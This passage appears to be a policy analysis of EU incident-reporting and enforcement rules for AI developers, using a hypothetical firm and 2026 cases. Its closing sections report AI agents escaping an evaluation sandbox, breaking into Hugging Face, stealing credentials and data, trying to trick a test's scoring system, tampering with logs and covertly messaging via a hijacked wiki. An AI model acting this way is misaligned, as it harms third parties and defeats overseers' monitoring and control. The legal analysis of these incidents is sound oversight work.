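The Digital Omnibus would extend the idea of a common portal to other laws. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) followed a principle that the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises as "report once, share many". The single entry point would pass each report to the responsible national authorities, according to *EU policy update November 2025* (2025) from CENTR, the association of Europe's national internet domain registries.

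The Council of the EU's June draft of the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows the Commission's wording beside the changes that national governments wanted. In the Commission's version, the portal would cover NIS2, DORA, the GDPR, the directive on critical infrastructure operators (CER) and the EU law on electronic identity (eIDAS). One submission could satisfy several of these laws, and a company could add to it later. ENISA could not read the reports unless one of the laws gave it access.

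The CRA would keep its own platform, and ENISA could build the new one on it. A CRA report on a severe incident would also count as the NIS2 report if it contained the information NIS2 requires. For the January theft, this could remove Larkfield's three NIS2 filings and reduce its total from 13 to 10. The three reports to the AI Office would remain, because the proposal does not put AI Act reports in the portal.

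Companies would have to start using the portal 18 months after the regulation enters into force, or 24 months after if the Commission found it unreliable or insecure. If the regulation entered into force on 1 July 2027, the portal would become compulsory on 1 January 2029, or on 1 July 2029 with the delay.

The GDPR's deadline is the only one the proposal changes. Companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 and would report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. Larkfield could then report the stolen conversations on Tuesday evening rather than Monday. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), the governments' negotiators first kept 72 hours because reports limited to high-risk breaches would concern the most sensitive data. They moved to 96 in June after several governments asked for more simplification. The change hardly matters for catastrophic risk,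 since data protection authorities seldom receive reports about model weights.

### The governments' answer

The Commission tried early on to reassure national authorities about the single-entry platform for reporting cyber incidents. Slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) record two technical workshops, the second with more than 150 participants from member states. According to Tar and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out details for single-entry cyber incident reporting platform*, the design would have kept companies' direct ties with national regulators and given governments a formal role in oversight.

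France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026) that an EU portal would add complexity. In comments collected in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026), Luxembourg supported the portal with conditions, while others preferred harmonised rules and a place to look them up.

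The governments agreed their position on 21 October in document ST 14756/26, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They had expected to agree it in late June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to AAVIT, a Czech technology association. The position rejects the EU-level portal and would give each country its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that ENISA would run only an information point.

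The June draft gives more detail, some of which may have changed by October. A company would answer a few questions, and the information point would use the answers to identify which reporting duties apply and direct the company to the right national portal. It could not accept, store or forward a report, or collect anything that identified the company or the incident.

The duty on national portals became weaker during June. One version required each portal to perform at least one task from a list that included receiving reports and passing them to other authorities. The next version seems to replace the list with a statement that a portal "may" offer relevant functions. Under that wording, a country could perhaps comply with little more than a page of links. The draft also seems to give companies 30 months, rather than 18, before they must report through the national portals.

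This version does not cover AI Act reports either. The June draft would have the Commission compare the definitions, thresholds and deadlines of the reporting laws within six months, as a step towards a unified approach, but the AI Act is not among the laws to be compared. Nothing in the accounts of the October position suggests that the governments added it.

Parliament has no position yet. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft on 25 June that included cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). In December the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise reported that negotiations in Parliament had paused because of a split in its largest group, the centre-right EPP. Parliament must vote before it can start talks with the governments. A deal by the end of the year no longer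 looks achievable, although Ireland, which chairs the Council until then, had hoped for one, according to CENTR's *EU policy update June 2026* (2026).

### Whether AI Act reports belong in a portal

DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) makes the clearest case for reporting under both the AI Act and the cybersecurity laws through a "genuinely single entry point" that uses the CRA platform. It argues that different deadlines raise costs by forcing companies to file updates before they know enough.

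Other industry groups want fewer reports but don't focus on the AI Act. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), an open letter, calls for one mechanism in place of 27 national contact points, so that companies can concentrate on containing an incident. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* also welcomes the portal. *Digital fitness check*, from a German industry federation, calls the portal a helpful first step but notes that the laws would still differ on what to report and when.

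That objection applies strongly to AI. Adding AI Act reports to the portal would not change the five days that the Code of Practice allows for reporting stolen weights. The portal would help if one submission counted under several laws. Larkfield could then notify the AI Office on Saturday by ticking a box, and would save no work by waiting. The office might learn of the theft sooner under the same deadline.

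The arguments against inclusion are mostly practical. The AI Office supervises a few dozen model developers, and they can already write to it directly, so a portal would save them little work. DIGITALEUROPE's single template would also have to cover events that no cyber form was designed for, such as a model deceiving its testers. A form with fields for affected users and hours of downtime would collect the wrong facts. And if each country runs its own portal, a report meant for the AI Office would first go through another body, perhaps a national agency with no role in supervising models.

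These problems weaken the case for sending full AI Act reports through a portal, but not for sending a first alert with only the developer's name, the kind of event and a contact. Nobody seems to have proposed this in the negotiations.

### Many sensitive reports in one place

A collection of incident reports would be valuable to an attacker because it would show which companies have intruders, what the defenders have noticed and sometimes which weaknesses are still open. A spy who had stolen from a developer could learn from its report whether anyone had discovered the theft.

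The Commission's proposal reduces this danger by denying ENISA access to most reports, and it requires a check of the portal's security before companies have to use it. But companies must be able to retrieve their earlier submissions, so the portal has to store them. An intruder who controlled the system might be able to read them even if ENISA's staff could not.

National portals spread the risk but do not obviously lower it. If each portal had a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in every year, a single portal would create a 1 per cent annual chance of exposing all the reports. With 27 independent portals, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 24 per cent, but each break-in would expose only some of the reports. For ordinary companies the expected loss is the same, and many small leaks may be better than one large one.

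Spreading reports across national authorities would benefit frontier developers less. Several of the largest, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have their main EU offices in Dublin, so the Irish authorities would probably hold many of their reports either way. Anonymity is also difficult with so few developers, since a report about the theft of a model trained on a very large cluster could apply to only a handful of companies.

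The AI Office already holds more dangerous information than incident reports usually contain. Signatories send it descriptions of every security measure that protects their models, while an incident report usually describes one failure that the company is already repairing. Adding short theft alerts to a cyber portal would therefore create little extra risk if they left out how the thieves got in, but storing developers' full security files there would create a lot.

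## Which regulator is in charge

No authority would lead a joint investigation into the January theft. The AI Office would ask how Larkfield protected the flagship model's weights, Ireland's NIS2 authority would examine the network, and data protection authorities would look into the stolen conversations. Austria's financial supervisor would question Halden, and could reach Larkfield through the terms of Halden's contract.

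### Larkfield's supervisors

| What Larkfield does | Law | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the flagship and the open-weight model | AI Act, rules for models | AI Office |
| Runs its own chat service and app on the flagship | AI Act, rules for AI systems | AI Office |
| Sells API access to a start-up that builds a hiring tool | AI Act, rules for AI systems | A national market surveillance authority, over the start-up |
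| Sells API access to Halden for loan scoring | AI Act, rules for AI systems; DORA | Normally Austria's financial supervisor, over Halden |
| Runs the network behind the API, if it is a cloud provider | NIS2 | Ireland's NIS2 authority |
| Sells the app | CRA | Market surveillance authorities wherever the app is on sale, from December 2027 |
| Holds customers' personal data | GDPR | Ireland's data protection authority as lead, or every country's |
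| Uses its strongest model internally | AI Act, if the model counts as on the market | AI Office, if anyone |

The laws have different rules for which country is responsible. Under Article 26 of NIS2, a cloud provider comes under the country where it mainly takes its cybersecurity decisions. If it takes them outside the EU, it comes under the country where it runs its security operations or, failing that, the one where most of its EU staff work. Larkfield again comes under Ireland.

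A company has a lead authority under the GDPR only if one of its EU offices decides why and how the company uses personal data, according to a 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board. If Larkfield makes those decisions in California, the data protection authority of any EU country whose residents lost data can investigate. The January calendar includes only one notification, on the assumption that Larkfield makes those decisions in Dublin.

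The CRA has no lead country. Its chapters on supervision and fines start to apply on 11 December 2027, so there are no CRA fines for failing to report during the first 15 months of that duty. For high-risk AI products, the CRA gives cybersecurity supervision to the authority designated under the AI Act, but the AI Omnibus makes the AI Office responsible only for obligations under the AI Act itself. If Larkfield sold a hiring app built on its own model, it's unclear who would check that the app complies with the CRA.

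Of these bodies, the NIS2 authority has the most practical powers over security. Without waiting for an incident, it can inspect a large cloud provider on site, order audits and scan its systems. As a last resort, it can seek to have the chief executive temporarily banned from managing the company. But its inspectors could visit sites in Dublin, not the data centre in California, and NIS2 gives them no particular reason to focus on AI models.

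### Brussels and the national authorities

The AI Omnibus left the Commission's sole power over models alone, so the dispute in the negotiations was about AI systems. Under the final text of Article 75, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model underneath. It also supervises AI systems that are part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms. National authorities keep four kinds of system even when one company built everything:

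- AI related to products under EU product laws, such as medical devices and lifts
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems used in the administration of justice

The Commission's 2025 proposal had excluded only the first of these, and Parliament and the Council added the other exclusions. The recitals give reasons for supervision by both the AI Office and national authorities. Supervision by the AI Office is more coherent because it already supervises the models. But some sectors already have a specialist supervisor, and a banking or policing authority knows things about its field that the Commission doesn't.

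National authorities also gained some say over the systems they no longer supervise. If an authority has good reason to suspect a breach, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the office must reply within four months. The office must also notify the national authority before restricting a system in that country's market, and must pass on reports of serious incidents.

For catastrophic risk, most of this division seems sensible. If Larkfield releases an agent built on the flagship, one office can compare the agent's behaviour with the company's report on the model. The infrastructure exception is more awkward. If Larkfield built software to run a power grid, a national authority would supervise the software, the AI Office would supervise the model inside it, and the two would have to combine their findings.

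*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) cites a European Parliament briefing which found that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact. The deadline was 2 August 2025. Countries have to send requests to the AI Office through that contact, so a country without one has no regular way to make them.

### Information, evaluations, measures and fines

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers only when dialogue is not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

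The AI Office's first formal power, under Article 91, is to request documents and information, which it first did in August 2026. A wrong, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine. For models, the European Commission's *Article 101* sets a single maximum of 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent or €7.5 million, but that figure comes from the rules on AI systems.

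Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model when its information is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks. The office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and can appoint independent experts.

Evaluators can get extensive access to a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) mentions the weights, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is the closest thing in the AI Act to a security inspection of a frontier model. The Commission may also require the developer to disable logs that would record what the evaluators do, as far as confidentiality requires. Developers also use those logs to notice someone copying weights, so an evaluator's account with no logs would be an attractive target. The evaluators must commit to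 security protocols, and the Commission would do well to set strict ones.

The third power is to request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds, and the wording leaves a gap for weight security:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the ordinary duties of model providers
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level
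- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

The first item does not cover the duty to secure the weights, which is in Article 55. If the AI Office learned from Larkfield's answers that the weights were badly protected, it could not request better protection under that item. It would have to evaluate the model first and find a serious risk, go straight to a restriction, or fine the company for breaking Article 55. A developer would probably offer improvements during the dialogue that the office can hold before requesting measures, and the Commission can make such commitments binding. But the office would be negotiating without being able to fall back on a direct request for better protection.

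As the last step, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. It must impose the fine within five years of the conduct, but each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

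The AI Office has stronger powers over Larkfield's chatbot than over the model that runs it. For AI systems it supervises, the Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover, or €2.5 million a day for a company that takes in €50 million a day. For models, Articles 91 to 93 do not allow surprise visits to the place where the weights are stored, and Article 101 mentions periodic penalties but does not provide for any.

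### Whether the Commission can take a model off the market

Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry and a member of the Irish AI Advisory Council, told MLex in September 2026 that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. He considers fines its strongest power. The law firm WSGR, by contrast, says the office can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in serious cases". The Commission has made the same claim several times.

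The AI Act mostly supports WSGR's reading. Article 93 allows the Commission to request all three steps, and Article 101 allows it to fine a provider that does not comply, so Larkfield would be breaking the law if it ignored the request. But Scannell is right that these articles give the Commission no means of removing the model itself if Larkfield refuses. The Act's wording reflects this limit, since it refers to a "decision" to withdraw or recall AI systems but to a request for models.

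At €50 million a day, Larkfield's turnover is €18.25 billion a year and the maximum fine is about €548 million. If a fifth of its sales were in the EU, they would come to €3.65 billion a year, so paying the fine and continuing to sell would be cheaper than losing those sales. The Commission could presumably fine Larkfield again if it kept refusing, but each fine would need separate findings and a separate reply period. A listed company would also have to explain to investors and customers why it was defying a recall, which may put more pressure on it than the fines.

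Since 10 August, Article 5(3) of the AI Act's implementing regulation has allowed the Commission to order urgent interim measures by decision, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". To do so, the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

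This looks like the power that Scannell thought was missing, but it may not survive a legal challenge. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. A provider could argue that an order to stop selling a model is a new power, which only Parliament and the Council can create. The penalty for disobeying such an order is also unclear, because Article 101 allows fines for failing to follow a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

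So the Commission can lawfully demand that a model be withdrawn from the EU market and fine a developer that refuses. It may also be able to order a withdrawal urgently. As Scannell points out, these powers would not help with the open-weight model, because copies would remain on the internet.

### The dispute over access to Mythos

The test of these powers that drew the most attention in 2026 concerned access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It began before the AI Office could use the powers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026).

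EU institutions wanted access too. LaCasse wrote in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that in early May Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the EU would ensure access "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began in August. OpenAI then offered the Commission access to its new model, saying it aimed to help defend Europe's institutions and utilities.

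At a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not led to access, and stressed that the company would come under her office's jurisdiction in August. At the same hearing, Despina Spanou, from the Commission's digital department, wanted less focus on Mythos and more on the basic defences that NIS2 and the CRA require, while Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, thought models like Mythos would bring a few painful years but help defenders in the end.

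Anthropic later promised ENISA access, about three months before the Commission confirmed on 10 September that the agency could use Mythos 5, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that ENISA got access three months after Anthropic's selected partners. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It still did not have access to a newer version of Anthropic's model, Mythos 5.1.

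The US government caused at most part of the delay. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. The withdrawal accounts for 19 days of the delay. ENISA waited ten more weeks, and the public accounts do not explain why. US officials may have wanted a say in which foreign bodies got the model, or the two sides may have been slow to agree on terms.

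The American order matters more for its possible future effects than for its effects so far. If the AI Office demanded access to a model under Article 92 while US law forbade the developer to share it abroad, the developer would have to break one of the laws or stop offering the model in the EU. Withdrawing the model would leave the AI Office with much weaker grounds for its demand, but European defenders would also lose access to it. The threat of an EU fine could not easily persuade a developer to defy an export ban from its home government.

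ENISA tests the model with Anthropic's agreement, not as its supervisor, and has no power to demand the next version. Its work can show which systems need patching and how urgently. The AI Office is responsible for judging whether Anthropic protects the weights well enough and has assessed the model's risks properly.

ENISA supports the Commission department that contains the AI Office, and the Commission told MLex that it was working with ENISA on the summer's hacking incidents. But the AI Act does not set out how ENISA's findings from a voluntary test become evidence in an Article 92 evaluation. An agreement between ENISA and the AI Office, written before the next such model appears, would settle this without new legislation.

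### What the AI Office's staff can do

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, two and a half years before the office could enforce the rules on models. Before August 2026, Henna Virkkunen told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that more than 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The figures may refer to different dates or ways of counting.

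The code's drafters expected the systemic-risk rules to cover 5 to 15 providers. If they do, 36 staff amount to between two and seven people per provider to read its safety framework, model reports, regular updates and any incident reports. The office sent its August questions to more than 30 companies, which is about one staff member per company, while Larkfield alone has 900 staff.

A team of this size can probably read what developers send and notice when something is missing. It could run one or two deep evaluations at a time with outside experts, though Christoph warns that few people are qualified to assess frontier models. The team would struggle if two developers had a crisis in the same month. LaCasse cites a Politico report that some officials in the office thought it was understaffed and lacked the authority within the EU hierarchy to respond to a major crisis.

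The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the present number, according to Christoph. The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office many AI systems to supervise. It also requires "adequate resources" for the office, but subject to the normal EU budget, which guarantees no particular number of staff. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but the new text has no such provision for models.

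The safety staff's backgrounds are encouraging for weight security, because judging a developer's defences is cybersecurity work. Since the team is small, the August questions are a sensible first move, as written questions take the office little time and leave most of the work to the developer. But a small team will find it harder to catch a developer whose answers are careful but wrong.

### Two fines for one theft

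The table shows the maximum fines for Larkfield, assuming a turnover of €18.25 billion. The higher of the two amounts in each pair applies.

| Law | Maximum | For Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, models | 3% or €15 million | €548 million |
| AI Act, AI systems | 3% or €15 million for most duties; 7% or €35 million for banned practices | €548 million; €1.28 billion |
| GDPR | 2% or €10 million for the specific security and reporting duties; 4% or €20 million for the basic principles | €365 million; €730 million |
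| NIS2, essential entities | At least 2% or €10 million; countries may go higher | €365 million |
| CRA, from December 2027 | 2.5% or €15 million | €456 million |
| DORA | Only if Larkfield becomes a critical supplier: 1% of daily turnover a day for up to six months | About €91 million |

Two regulators can sometimes fine a company for the same event. However, Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids trying or punishing someone twice for the same offence, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. The rule covers administrative fines severe enough to count as punishment, and it applies when the facts and the company are the same and the first decision is final.

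The Court of Justice allowed exceptions in a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost. The postal regulator and the competition authority had both fined bpost over the same discount scheme. A court annulled the first fine, and bpost argued that the second was invalid too. The Court of Justice held that two sets of proceedings are acceptable if the laws have different legitimate aims and make the duplication foreseeable. The authorities must also coordinate, act close together in time and keep the total penalty proportionate to the offence.

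Some of the laws have their own rules on repeat fines. If a data protection authority has fined a company, the NIS2 authority cannot fine it for the same conduct, though it can still order improvements. For AI systems, Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same act. The AI Omnibus recitals repeat this for systems on very large platforms, and add that authorities need the company's agreement to use information gathered under the AI Act in a DSA case, or vice versa. Article 101, which covers models, requires a proportionate fine but does not mention other authorities' penalties.

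In the January case, the AI Office could fine Larkfield for failing to protect the weights, and the Irish data protection authority could fine it for losing the conversations. The two fines could in theory total about €1.28 billion. The NIS2 authority could not also fine Larkfield if the data protection fine came first, and the CRA's fines would not yet apply. Larkfield would argue that there was one break-in through one flaw. The regulators would answer that the laws protect different things, so guarding weights on a server is a separate matter from guarding users' messages. The regulators' argument seems better, but a court might see a single set of facts.

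In that case the order of the decisions could matter a great deal. A final fine of €2 million over the conversations might help Larkfield contest a much larger one over the weights, especially since Article 101 has no coordination rule. Larkfield would then have a reason to settle the privacy case quickly. The AI Office and the data protection authority could prevent this by agreeing early on which part of the theft each will punish. Even if the AI Office could no longer fine Larkfield, it could still evaluate the model and require changes, because the rule against double punishment does not cover purely corrective measures.

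## The AI incidents of 2026 under these laws

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets. The incident was the first serious test of the reporting rules, and it happened about three weeks before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Both companies have published accounts of it, so readers can check who had to tell whom, and when.

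### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products to see what the models could do without them. The set included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents, copies of a model that each work through a task, looked for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

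A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took rows from private data sets, files from a related test, and passwords and keys for cloud accounts and the company's messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and data sets on its platform.

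| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff let it continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal server running software made by JFrog | OpenAI's security team |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the software to JFrog | JFrog |
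| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the cyber evaluations | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents get out again, through a different flaw | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The public |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its own models and tells Hugging Face | Both companies |
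| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report | The public |

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the event as an unprecedented cyber incident and promised to share more. Fortune (2026) reported that three days later OpenAI still had not given a date for a full account, while executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding details.

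The August report acknowledged missed warnings. The team that saw agents getting online in May did not get word to the people who handled the July alert, so those people repaired the server without understanding what the agents had been using it for. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) made this its main finding. OpenAI also admitted that training had sometimes rewarded agents for tampering with their surroundings, and that its monitoring of the models' reasoning did not cover these evaluations. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

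METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also reports that agents spent days trying to trick the test's scoring system, and that some tried to tamper with logs, which is important for the American laws.

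### Whether OpenAI owed the AI Office a report

The AI Act excludes testing on a model before its release. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the German think tank cep, that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The Next Web raised the same doubt about the research model in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider this breach reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

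GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement seems to settle the point in favour of Bastians and Herbosch. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association, pointed out in July that Sol was already released and available in Europe. According to OpenAI's technical report, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and another copied private data into a public data set. The exclusion covers only testing before release, so it does not cover Sol's part. OpenAI could answer that it tested Sol without the usual safeguards, but the Act's duties apply to the model, and Sol without its safeguards is still a released model.

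Sol took part partly by chance. If OpenAI had run the evaluation only on the research model, whether the law applied to the same break-in would have depended on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission has said that it might. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. But only a few OpenAI staff used the research model, and only for research, so it is a weak case for treating internal use as placing a model on the market.

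To count as a serious incident, the breach must also match one of the grave harms in the Act's definition. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in that definition are undefined or vague. Nobody was hurt in July, and the agents took over servers without destroying them. Exposure of many people's personal data might count as a fundamental-rights breach, but Hugging Face was still checking for such exposure when it announced the attack.

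The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fits much better because its category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks. So OpenAI owed the report under the code, but it is doubtful that the Act's own list required it.

OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July, which gave it until 25 July to report under the code. It notified the AI Office, but the date of its formal report is not public. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the news became public. If so, OpenAI's first contact was well within the deadline. In any case, the AI Office could not have fined it for reporting late until 2 August.

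### What Hugging Face, OpenAI and JFrog owed under the other laws

Hugging Face probably had the clearest duty to report of the three companies. It sells computing capacity on which customers run their own applications, so it looks like a cloud provider under NIS2. An intruder with administrator-level access could easily have caused severe disruption. The detailed NIS2 rules for cloud providers require only that the access be "suspectedly" malicious, and Hugging Face had good reason to suspect malice because it did not know who the intruder was for a week. If it was reasonably certain of the attack by Monday 13 July, the early warning was due on Tuesday and the fuller notification on Thursday.

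Thursday would also have been the GDPR deadline, if the stolen material included personal data and put people at risk. Hugging Face published its announcement that day and had already reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Neither step replaces a report to a CSIRT or a data protection authority. It is not public whether Hugging Face also sent those reports, which authorities normally keep confidential.

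OpenAI's position under NIS2 depends on whether selling model access makes a company a cloud provider, which is unsettled. If it does, the damage to OpenAI's own network may well have been reportable. By 19 July agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI rebuilt that cluster and hired outside investigators, which could easily have cost more than the €500,000 threshold. But none of the criteria for cloud providers covers break-ins that a company's own software commits elsewhere, unless somebody is injured. OpenAI could therefore have sent a CSIRT a correct NIS2 report that described its own losses and barely mentioned Hugging Face.

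On the known facts, the GDPR probably required nothing from OpenAI regarding its customers' data, because the agents did not reach that data. OpenAI's duties regarding the private data that its agents copied from Hugging Face are less clear. DORA would have applied only if a bank's critical services had suffered, and there is no sign of that.

The flaw in OpenAI's test environment was in JFrog's software. JFrog sells this software to companies that install it themselves, so it is an ordinary product under the CRA. JFrog had no CRA reporting duty in July, because the duty started on 11 September. The duty also covers products that were already on the market by then, so if the same events happened today, JFrog would have to report the flaw within 24 hours of becoming reasonably certain that a malicious actor had exploited it.

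If OpenAI had told JFrog on 6 July that its agents had used the flaw to take control of a server, JFrog's early warning would have been due on 7 July and its fuller notification on 9 July, both before the agents entered Hugging Face. Fixing that flaw would not have stopped the agents, since they got out through another one. But a CSIRT and ENISA would have known that AI agents at a leading laboratory were breaking into its own systems. When Hugging Face announced an attack by an unknown AI agent a week later, someone there might have connected the two incidents before OpenAI did.

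This chain is weak at its first step because the CRA binds the software's maker, not the customer who discovers the exploitation. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog because that is good practice among security teams. A laboratory that blocked the flaw without telling anyone would have broken no CRA rule, and JFrog's reporting deadline would never have started to run.

Hugging Face's own servers also had previously unknown flaws. These servers run an online service, and the CRA covers such servers only when an installed product needs them to work, so it is doubtful that the CRA required a report on those flaws. The agents also changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed an alteration, which nobody merged or released. If that code belonged to software that Hugging Face distributes, the event would have come close to the CRA's other reporting trigger, a severe incident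 affecting a product's security, which does not require a malicious actor.

### Whether an AI agent can be a malicious actor

JFrog's hypothetical duty depends on the term "malicious actor", which the CRA does not define. The people involved have mostly denied malice. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told reporters that the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Fortune (2026) quoted a Hugging Face engineer who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI said the models were only trying to solve the test.

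A software maker's lawyer could reasonably argue that the actor must be OpenAI, because software has no legal personality, and that OpenAI meant no harm. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit filed in the United States in September also argue that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct, while OpenAI calls the case without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). If the agents' conduct counts as OpenAI's, then perhaps OpenAI's innocent purpose counts too. The CRA's recitals also exclude flaws that someone finds without malicious intent during good-faith testing.

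But that recital protects testing meant to make the system's owner and users safer, and the agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat in an exam. Most human burglars also break in to take something rather than to cause damage, and people still consider them malicious towards the owner. The extracts OpenAI published from the agents' reasoning strengthen the comparison. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and weighed that against its goal, while others refused to take part because they judged it unethical.

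The 24-hour deadline for an early warning is a practical reason to think the duty doesn't depend on the intruder's real motive. A maker will rarely know by then whether the intruder was a criminal, a spy or a test that had got out of control. Hugging Face needed a week and a message from OpenAI to find out. If motive mattered, makers would have to finish investigating before sending the warning.

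On balance, an agent that exploits a flaw without the owner's permission should count, at least until the maker has good evidence of an accident. A maker that learns of the flaw from the laboratory, as JFrog did, has that evidence from the start and could fairly conclude that it has no obligation. That is a poor result, because others could exploit the same flaw. The Commission could settle this in its CRA guidance without changing the law.

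### The German wiki, RubyGems and Anthropic's incidents

Other cases came to light after July, though several had happened earlier. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to pass messages to one another, leaving roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters had found that the company's leaders knew about it weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

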